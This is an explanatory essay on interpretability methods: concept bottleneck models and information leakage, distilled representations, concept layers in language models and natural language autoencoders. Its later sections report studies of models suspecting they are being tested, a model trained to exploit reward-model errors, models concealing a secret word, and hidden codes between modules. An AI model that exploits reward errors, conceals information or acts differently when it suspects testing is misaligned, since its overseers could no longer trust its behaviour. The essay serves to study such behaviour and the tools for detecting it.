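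With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, and concept labels with a tenth of the answers' noise variance, the bound is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, the bound rises to about 0.5. The advantage therefore depends on having a few reliable concepts, which people supply.

Concepts can also protect a model from misleading correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network identified 37% of the birds correctly, while the concept models identified 50 to 52%. Each concept occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, so the background predicts it poorly. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to improve out-of-distribution generalisation in this way.

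### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is really a flaw in the image, they can correct its score, and the second module then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Independent models gained the most from corrections. On the X-rays, they were slightly worse than the others before correction but best once all ten concepts had been corrected, because their second module had been trained on true concept labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse after correction because its second module had been trained on scores that didn't match the concepts, rather than on the true values.

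On the bird task, the sequential and joint models passed on raw scores that could take any value, so there was no obvious number for "yes". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues replaced its score with one near the top or bottom of its usual range. Corrections worked better when the joint model passed on probabilities between 0 and 1, but this version's accuracy without corrections was 77.6%, down from 80.1% with raw scores.

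These tests are direct evidence that the second module uses the concepts. The bird tests overstate how much corrections help, though, because the experimenters gave every bird of a species the same majority-vote labels and assumed that the person making corrections never makes mistakes. A successful correction is also evidence only about the model. Swelling may be a good sign of arthritis, so correcting the model's swelling score can improve its arthritis grade, even if reducing the swelling in a real knee would leave the arthritis unchanged.

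### What a score of 0.83 can carry

The first module might give a crow a score of 0.83 for "has wings" and a gull a score of 0.87. A person would read both as "yes", but if black birds usually score below 0.85 and white ones above it, the second module can infer a bird's colour from its score. A yes or no carries at most one bit, while a score with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Researchers call this extra information "leakage". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the exact scores provide about the answer beyond what the rounded scores provide.

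*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed leakage with a task in which the concepts were useless. A model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only its scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". If the scores carried only that information, a second module using them should be right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

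The modules were trained one after the other, so the first was never rewarded for helping to tell odd numbers from even ones. Its scores leaked that information anyway, because a score depends on how much an image looks like a 4, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ran a similar test on other data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with exact scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones, which confirms that the extra information was in the decimals.

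Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. They scored the model by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model given only the true signs of the first two quantities can score at most 0.875. Those signs differ in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, and the third quantity then decides the answer. The model therefore has to guess on a quarter of the pairs, and it gets half of those right on average.

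The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unlabelled unit didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't reliably hold the missing concept and sometimes held information about the two labelled concepts instead.

Rounding the scores to yes or no limits how many bits they can carry, but the limit may still be loose. Identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8 bits, while 112 rounded answers can carry up to 112 bits. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits. A second module's success therefore doesn't prove that the named concepts are relevant to the answer.

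### Predicting a concept and containing nothing else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the fault lies in the training objective, which requires each part of the message to predict its concept but doesn't require it to contain only that concept. A score that reveals wings perfectly satisfies the objective equally well whether or not it also reveals colour. On this view, the labelled layer in the usual models isn't an information bottleneck.

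The argument is easier to see if we divide up the information in a message. Let Ĉ be the model's score for a concept and C the true label. Because the model computes Ĉ from the image X alone,

I(X;Ĉ) = I(C;Ĉ) + I(X;Ĉ|C)

The first term on the right is the information the score carries about its concept. The second is any further information it carries about the image once we know the true label. Ordinary concept training increases the first term but does not constrain the second. The second term is zero only if all images with wings produce the same distribution of scores, whether they show a crow, a gull or a bat.

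*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes "minimal" concept bottleneck models, which aim for this condition. Meeting it would also give corrections a clear meaning. If every winged animal produces the same kind of message, we know what to send when someone changes "no wings" to "wings". A leaky model has many possible messages for "wings", and choosing one also chooses the animal's colour. However, a minimal model does worse when the named concepts leave out information the task needs, because it can no longer use leakage to fill the gaps.

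### A penalty on information about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the whole of I(X;C), where C now stands for the concept scores. Their training objective is to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

where Z is the image network's internal representation and Y is the answer. This applies the information bottleneck objective to the concept layer. In practice, the first two terms become the usual losses for predicting concepts and answers. One version of the method estimates the third term directly, and another replaces it with a term based on the entropy of the scores.

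The table shows the accuracy of a standard jointly trained model with exact scores, with and without the directly estimated penalty. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained only to predict the answer.

| Images | Concept model | With penalty | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 70.8% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 87.6% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Everyday objects (aPY) | 79.7% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

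The penalty nearly closed the gap on the objects, but on the birds it recovered less than two of the 21 missing points. The best of the newer designs reached 77.8% on the birds with the penalty. Koh and colleagues' joint model had scored 80.1% on the same collection without any penalty, so differences in the training setup can matter more than the penalty.

Galliamov and colleagues describe the gains in accuracy as uniform, but their results for animals don't support this. They tested seven kinds of concept model with two versions of the penalty, and seven of the 14 combinations were less accurate than the unmodified model, mostly by less than a percentage point.

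They tested leakage on the birds with a score for extra information inside single concepts. The penalty reduced the score from 4.69 to 2.00 in the standard joint model. In an independently trained model with rounded concepts, the score fell only from 3.77 to 3.69, well within the margin of error. Removing the most useful half of the concepts had a larger effect, raising leakage in the joint model to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.23 with it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measure leakage about the answer separately from leakage about other concepts. They report that their measures are better than earlier ones, so these figures may not be definitive.

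Corrections also worked better. Accuracy on the birds, averaged over different numbers of corrected concepts, rose from 54% to 65%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced 64 of the concepts with random ones.

It's less clear that compression caused these improvements. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in each layer during training and found that the unmodified models often compressed the image more than the penalised ones did. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful detail along with the noise, while theirs first gain information about the answer and then compress selectively. If they are right, a model with less total information about the image could leak more. The penalised models also needed a different, variational encoder, and a comparison of six values of β, the penalty's strength, was inconclusive, so some of the gain may come from the other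 changes.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. A list of concepts is complete if the image provides no further information about the answer once we know the concepts, but few real lists are complete. If the list omits "has scales", a model without leakage will struggle to recognise reptiles. In the paper's tests on the birds, reducing the number of concepts harmed models that limit leakage, such as independently trained ones, more than it harmed other models.

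He proposes to judge leakage by what happens when someone corrects a concept. During training, the model must also give the right answer when all its concepts are set to their true values. He calls leakage that survives this training "benign" because it adds information without interfering with corrections. He reports that such models can be both accurate and correctable.

This is a good answer to the practical complaint that leaky models can't be corrected, but it doesn't make the message easier to read. A doctor who sees ten scores still can't tell what other information the second module takes from them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an explanation missing a necessary concept is incomplete with or without leakage, but a model without leakage would at least reveal the gap by failing. He considers the use of misleading regularities a legitimate worry, though not one specific to concept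 models.

### Distilled representations

A different remedy is to keep only the part of a code that several networks would use in the same way. Hoagy Cunningham, in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, tested this idea with Misha Wagner on autoencoders that had to store 2N random binary digits in N numbers. The loss combined the error in rebuilding all 2N digits with the difference between the N numbers and the first N digits. Only the first N digits therefore had a prescribed place in the code.

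The autoencoders learned to hide the second half in small variations of the first. For example, an encoder could send 1.03 when the prescribed digit is 1 and the hidden digit is also 1, and 0.97 when the hidden digit is 0. The deviation of 0.03 adds 0.0009 to the squared error for that number. Without it, the decoder would have to guess 0.5 for the hidden digit, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Sending the hidden digits therefore reduces the total error, even though each message stays close to what the designer prescribed.

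Cunningham then removed most of the hidden part in three steps:

1. Train eight autoencoders separately, so that each can develop its own way of hiding the second half.
2. Freeze the eight decoders.
3. Train a new encoder from scratch, with a randomly chosen decoder reading its messages in each batch.

If one decoder maps 1.03 to a hidden 1 and another maps it to a hidden 0, the new encoder can't use that value to communicate the hidden digit to both. All eight decoders interpret the prescribed digits the same way, so the encoder can still communicate those, and it learned to do so quickly. For the hidden half, the decoders' outputs were slightly worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

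The method also worked when fewer than one training example in 50 had prescribed places for its digits. This matters because the method is intended to make a powerful AI system report what it represents about a situation, and people would know the correct report only in some cases. They would want the system to report in the same way in the others.

These are toy results with random digits, and Cunningham points out that stopping training early would have had the same effect, because the prescribed half was learned first. Some setups failed, including ones with encoders that were too weak. The method also requires several autoencoders, and they may find too few useful extensions of the prescribed code. The most serious weakness is that separate networks might encode hidden information in the same way, and then choosing the decoder at random would not remove it.

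Cunningham's *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found this in a test with the bird photographs that kept each photograph's own labels instead of giving a whole species the same ones. With shared labels, a network can recognise the species first and then fill in all its attributes, which makes the concepts look easier to predict than they are. Predicting the separate labels is harder, and it shows the difference between the training methods much more clearly. All the figures are approximate.

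| Training | Species correct from predicted concepts | Species correct from true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 70% | 15% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Independent | close to 0% | 40 to 50% |

The joint model was the most accurate when it used its own concept scores but the least accurate when given the true ones, so much of its accuracy came from extra information in the concept layer.

Cunningham then trained two joint models separately and fed each one's concept scores into the other's second module. Accuracy hardly changed, contrary to his expectation. The two models had learned to encode the same hidden information in much the same way, mostly in the scores for concepts whose value rarely varies, since those scores have capacity left for other information.

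Both models started from the same pretrained image network, which appears to explain the agreement. Models trained from scratch didn't develop a shared hidden code, but they were also much less accurate, so the lack of pretraining may not be the only cause. The shared code also became less compatible when the models weighted the concept labels very differently. Training with mixed senders didn't help in those cases either. A small network could identify a message's sender 82 to 98% of the time, so the second module could learn a separate way to read each sender's messages.

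### Concept layers in language models

No short, agreed list of concepts covers everything language models write about, so their concept layers have to be very large. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model with 8.4 billion parameters, and *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) counts 33,732 labelled concepts in the model's concept layer. That is over nine times the 3,584 numbers in each internal vector of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. The layer restricts the form of the message without being narrow. The developers' later paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), extends the list to over a hundred thousand concepts, and they aim for millions.

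The developers say that Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Those models differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the concept layer itself affects performance. In a summary of the later paper, Guide Labs describes the drop in performance caused by the layer as a fixed offset that doesn't grow with the model. If that means a constant amount of extra prediction error, making up for it could still take more computing power as models grow, because each further reduction in error usually takes more computing power than the last.

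Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability as it increased the computing power for training a thousandfold. Concepts became easier to detect, less entangled with one another and better matched to their human labels, and a larger share of each prediction passed through them. An earlier company post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, says that the design forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts, but measuring that share makes sense only if part of a prediction can bypass them. All four measurements are the developer's own, and none tests whether changing a concept has the intended effect.

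Changing the topic of a text is the easiest test of such edits. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), a final linear layer connects each concept unit to related words, so setting the unit for "sport" to a high value should make the model write about sport. The paper reports that this steering works and that the units detect concepts in a prompt with accuracy less than 1% below that of a model trained only for detection. Guide Labs gives examples in which removing a concept from its model removed unwanted content. Tamkin and colleagues controlled topics in a similar way using learned codes that nobody had named in advance, so topic control doesn't require a layer of named concepts.

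Correcting a mistake is harder, because the concept has to affect the answer in the right way without affecting anything else. Koh and colleagues' X-ray models passed a test of this kind. *Interpretability without actionability* tested correction on medical questions, using an interface in Steerling-8B that replaces predicted concept values with chosen ones, and also tested other methods on Qwen. According to its subtitle, such methods cannot correct the models' errors "despite near-perfect internal representations".

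A forum post about *Steerling-8B* suggests a possible reason. Training rewards the concept units for matching human labels, so the model could look interpretable even if those units have little influence on what it writes. The poster had no experiment to support this, but Koh and colleagues observed a similar problem in an ordinary network trained to predict concepts as a side task. Editing a predicted concept in that network can't change the answer, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

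## Bottlenecks made of ordinary text

A bottleneck made of ordinary text doesn't need a list of named concepts like the one in Steerling-8B, because a sentence can describe almost anything. People also already know how to read text. In one recent design, a language model describes another model's internal state in words. In another, a language model condenses a long document for a second model that doesn't receive the original.

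### From a vector to words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method developed at Anthropic. Slava Chalnev arrived at a very similar one independently. It takes a single activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer of a language model computes at one position in a text, and passes it through a written description. Two modules, both made from copies of the model under study, do the work:

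1. The verbaliser gets the vector in place of one token of a fixed prompt, which asks for a description of it. It writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
2. The reconstructor reads only that description and computes a vector, which should match the original.

With a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,500 bits. A vector of 3,584 numbers at 16 bits each, the size used in Qwen2.5-7B, takes up over 57,000 bits. The text is therefore a bottleneck, though a fairly wide one.

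The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the mean vector would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The program first scales all vectors to the same length, so only their direction affects the score.

Training begins with a warm start, because a verbaliser that has not been trained on such vectors writes nonsense when given one. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text cut off at random points and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the vectors at the cutoff points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the summaries. After the warm start, the score is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

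The two modules then train together. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from writing differently than it did after the warm start. The scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the three Claude models tested.

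### Why a false description can score well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable or related to the vector's meaning. If the verbaliser wrote "a sonnet about Rome" whenever a vector came from a cake recipe, the reconstructor could learn that this phrase stands for recipes, and the score would be as high as if the description had mentioned cake. The warm start and the penalty keep the text readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up.

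Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the vector, but the description can still be wrong about what the vector does. Leakage in concept scores was a similar problem.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Nobody knows everything that a vector represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around facts that a vector could be expected to contain, such as a user's occupation when it was clear from the context. They then checked whether the descriptions revealed those facts. Results improved during joint training for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On one test, the version for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its accuracy after the warm start.

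They also looked for a private code between the two modules by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests don't rule out a code based on subject matter, such as the sonnet about Rome, because the subject stays the same after these changes.

Many claims in the descriptions were false. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual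 claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout joint training, while the writing got worse.

### What the descriptions helped to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

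In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

The researchers used a rhyme to test whether editing a description could change the model's output. The model was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's own activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect in Opus 4.6, though it worked in the smaller Claude Haiku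 3.5.

The result of a second intervention is harder to explain as the model repeating a word. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting difference vector made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would show that the state affects the choice but not that it is a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

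Anthropic has mainly used the method to check whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the model as suspicious if any of them referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark met this criterion, as did 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in which the model never voiced any suspicion, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

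The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a vector that tracked only artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves warn against reading the percentages as the strength of a belief. In one test, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning.

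The auditing test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had trained to exploit supposed errors in the program that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind this behaviour without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% without them. This result is encouraging, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on knowledge of the supposed errors already in its own weights instead of reading it from the vector.

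Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this general risk. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it could infer things that the vector doesn't contain. A simple linear readout is much less able to do this. The verbaliser also reads only one layer, and it may miss information that a model can't put into words. The method requires a lot of computation. Joint training for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing every position becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

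### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, a small group of researchers used Anthropic's published code to test how much the outcome depends on the summaries in the warm start. They trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model, with 20,000 documents instead of the 100,000 Anthropic used, and limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Their ordinary version scored 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

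The researchers first added the same sentence to every summary in the warm start, the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but joint training removed it within 100 of 780 rounds. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries. Mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200. We would expect this from a bottleneck, because the sentence was the same for every vector and so used up space without helping the reconstructor tell vectors apart.

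In the main experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to each text. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. At first, these statements were less useful to the reconstructor than ordinary summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructor scored 0.33 with the false statements, while one trained on ordinary summaries scored 0.61 with those summaries.

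The researchers then measured how many of the verbaliser's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text. For example, a description that mentioned dogs would be plausible for a passage about greyhounds. Claude Opus 4.8 divided the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored each from 0 (false) to 1 (true), giving generous partial credit and skipping claims it couldn't check. The scores don't measure whether a description is right about the model's internal processing, and nobody knows the true answer to that.

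| Summaries in the warm start | Plausibility before joint training | Plausibility after joint training | Final reconstruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Joint training nearly closed the gap in reconstruction between the false and ordinary versions, but the false version was still about a tenth as plausible as the ordinary one. Joint training also made the ordinary version less truthful than it was after the warm start. If rewarding reconstruction led to true descriptions, plausibility should have risen substantially in both versions.

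The researchers suggest two ways false text could carry so much information. First, even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last few words of the text correctly, and those words matter a great deal for reconstruction. A version trained only on the final passage of each summary, which describes those words, scored 0.67. Second, the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, much as lists of numbers passed on a preference for cats.

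In a quick follow-up, the researchers replaced the summaries in the warm start with the last 64 tokens of the text, which they trained the verbaliser to quote. It quoted them poorly, and the two modules together scored only 0.19 before joint training, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary version. After joint training, both versions scored about 0.67. The new verbaliser wrote loose imitations of the original text, often with the right topic and usually with the right final word, but with invented details.

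Summaries, falsehoods and attempted quotations therefore led to almost the same score with very different text. The bottleneck didn't ensure that readable words kept their ordinary meaning. It removed words that didn't help reconstruction, such as the remarks about Carthage, but false statements can help. In these experiments, the starting text affected whether the descriptions were true much more than the bottleneck did. The penalty for drifting from the original writing style may be partly responsible, since it preserves whatever the model learned in the warm start, including falsehoods.

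Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said in May that the warm start introduces unknown biases, which they hadn't studied carefully. They tried to limit these by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, so that Claude wouldn't have to guess at an assistant's thoughts. Their descriptions for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate than those for Qwen. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Yet its reconstruction score was only 0.61, lower than either version in the table. The two groups used different judges and description lengths, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to treat a high score as a sign of truth. It also doesn't show whether a larger model would recover from a false warm start better than Qwen did.

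### Distinguishing a true description from a near copy

Denamganaï (2026) tested this weakness more directly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The experiment used a published autoencoder's reconstructor to turn each candidate description into a vector, which was then compared with the real one. Across 40 conversations, the right description beat those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A separate model then altered one claim in the right description, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered copies only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so we can't be confident that it did better than chance.

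Paraphrasing the right description made little difference, which again suggests that exact wording wasn't the problem. Denamganaï's explanation is that the training objective never requires a description to exclude a similar but false one. A description can identify its vector by theme alone, just as "a hospital letter about a heart operation" may identify one letter in a pile without giving the right date. The test assumes that the original description is true, but the verbaliser was built on Qwen2.5-7B, whose descriptions contained mostly false claims in the August experiments. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims.

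Denamganaï proposes adding an objective that rewards the modules for separating true descriptions from near copies. A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, tries a simpler correction with Qwen 3.6-27B, which is to reward correct names. It reports that the descriptions became more truthful and kept the information needed for reconstruction. The reward only checks for exact matches, so a false statement about a correct name could still earn it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbaliser. This could expose conventions that only the original pair shares, provided the independent reconstructor hasn't learned the same ones. Cunningham's use of several decoders had the same aim.

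Some evidence is more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. A verbaliser described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. Its descriptions included the secret word for most of the models, and training it further on such differences improved its results on models it hadn't seen. Because the researchers knew each word, this is a stronger test of the descriptions' truth than reconstruction is.

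### One language model that condenses for another

The second design passes text between models instead of vectors. In many AI systems, a small language model summarizes long documents, and a larger model answers a question from the summary. The summary is the message, and both models use its words in their ordinary sense because they weren't trained together. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2026) treat the small model (the "compressor") as a noisy channel between the document and the larger model (the "predictor").

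To measure how much a summary T reveals about its document X, they compare how likely the compressor is to write T for that document with how likely it is to write T for a document chosen at random:

I(X;T) ≈ average of log₂ [ p(t|x) / average over all documents x′ of p(t|x′) ]

Suppose a compressor summarizes four patient records. A summary it might write for one record, but almost never for the other three, is four times as likely for that record as on average across all four, so it gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information about which record it came from. A summary that is equally likely for two of the records, and almost never written for the other two, gives 1 bit. A generic sentence such as "the patient was treated" gives none, because it is equally likely for all four.

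The estimate can't exceed log₂ N for N documents, however detailed the summaries are. Once every summary clearly matches its own document, the estimate stops rising, even if some summaries contain the wrong dose. Denamganaï found the same weakness in reconstruction, which also rewards identifying the source without checking each claim. He et al. found that the estimate levelled off for the larger compressors on some datasets.

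They tested compressors from three families of open models on five datasets, including patient histories, company reports and scientific papers. The compressor received the question before it wrote, so unlike the sender in the ticket game, it didn't have to cover every possible question.

On the patient histories, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. Increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12%, and by only about 1% on the company reports. In these systems, the compressor mainly limited accuracy. However, the comparison starts from a very weak compressor and an already strong predictor. He et al. find that the gains from a larger predictor become small only once it has somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

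The larger, 7-billion-parameter compressor's summaries were 4.6 times shorter than the smaller one's and carried 5.4 times as many bits per token. If both figures describe the same summaries, the total information rose by only about 17%, and most of the gain in bits per token came from using fewer words. Because its summaries were shorter, the larger compressor needed only 1.3% more computation per summary.

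The researchers also varied the size of the channel by asking for summaries of three, six or nine sentences. Accuracy and the estimated information hardly changed, and larger compressors did better at every length. In this range, performance evidently depended more on how well the compressor found the relevant facts and stated them correctly than on the length of the summary. Of the compressor's faulty summaries, 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer, and 30% left out details that the predictor needed.

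Results were generally better when the estimated information was higher. On a collection of web pages, the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A more capable compressor both preserves more of a document and makes fewer mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that information caused the improvement. For compressors with 1 to 3 billion parameters, He and colleagues also had to calculate the probabilities with a different, larger model, which may bias the estimates.

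A short summary can sometimes lead to better answers than the whole document. On the patient histories, answers based on summaries from the best compressors with 7 to 8 billion parameters were four percentage points more accurate than those GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave from the full text. In a separate test on research reports, GPT-4o scored 2.3% higher with summaries from a 14-billion-parameter compressor than with the uncompressed search results, at 28% of the cost. Since compression can't add information about the answer, the compressors must have made the relevant facts easier to use. They could do this because they had already learned to read text before being used as compressors.
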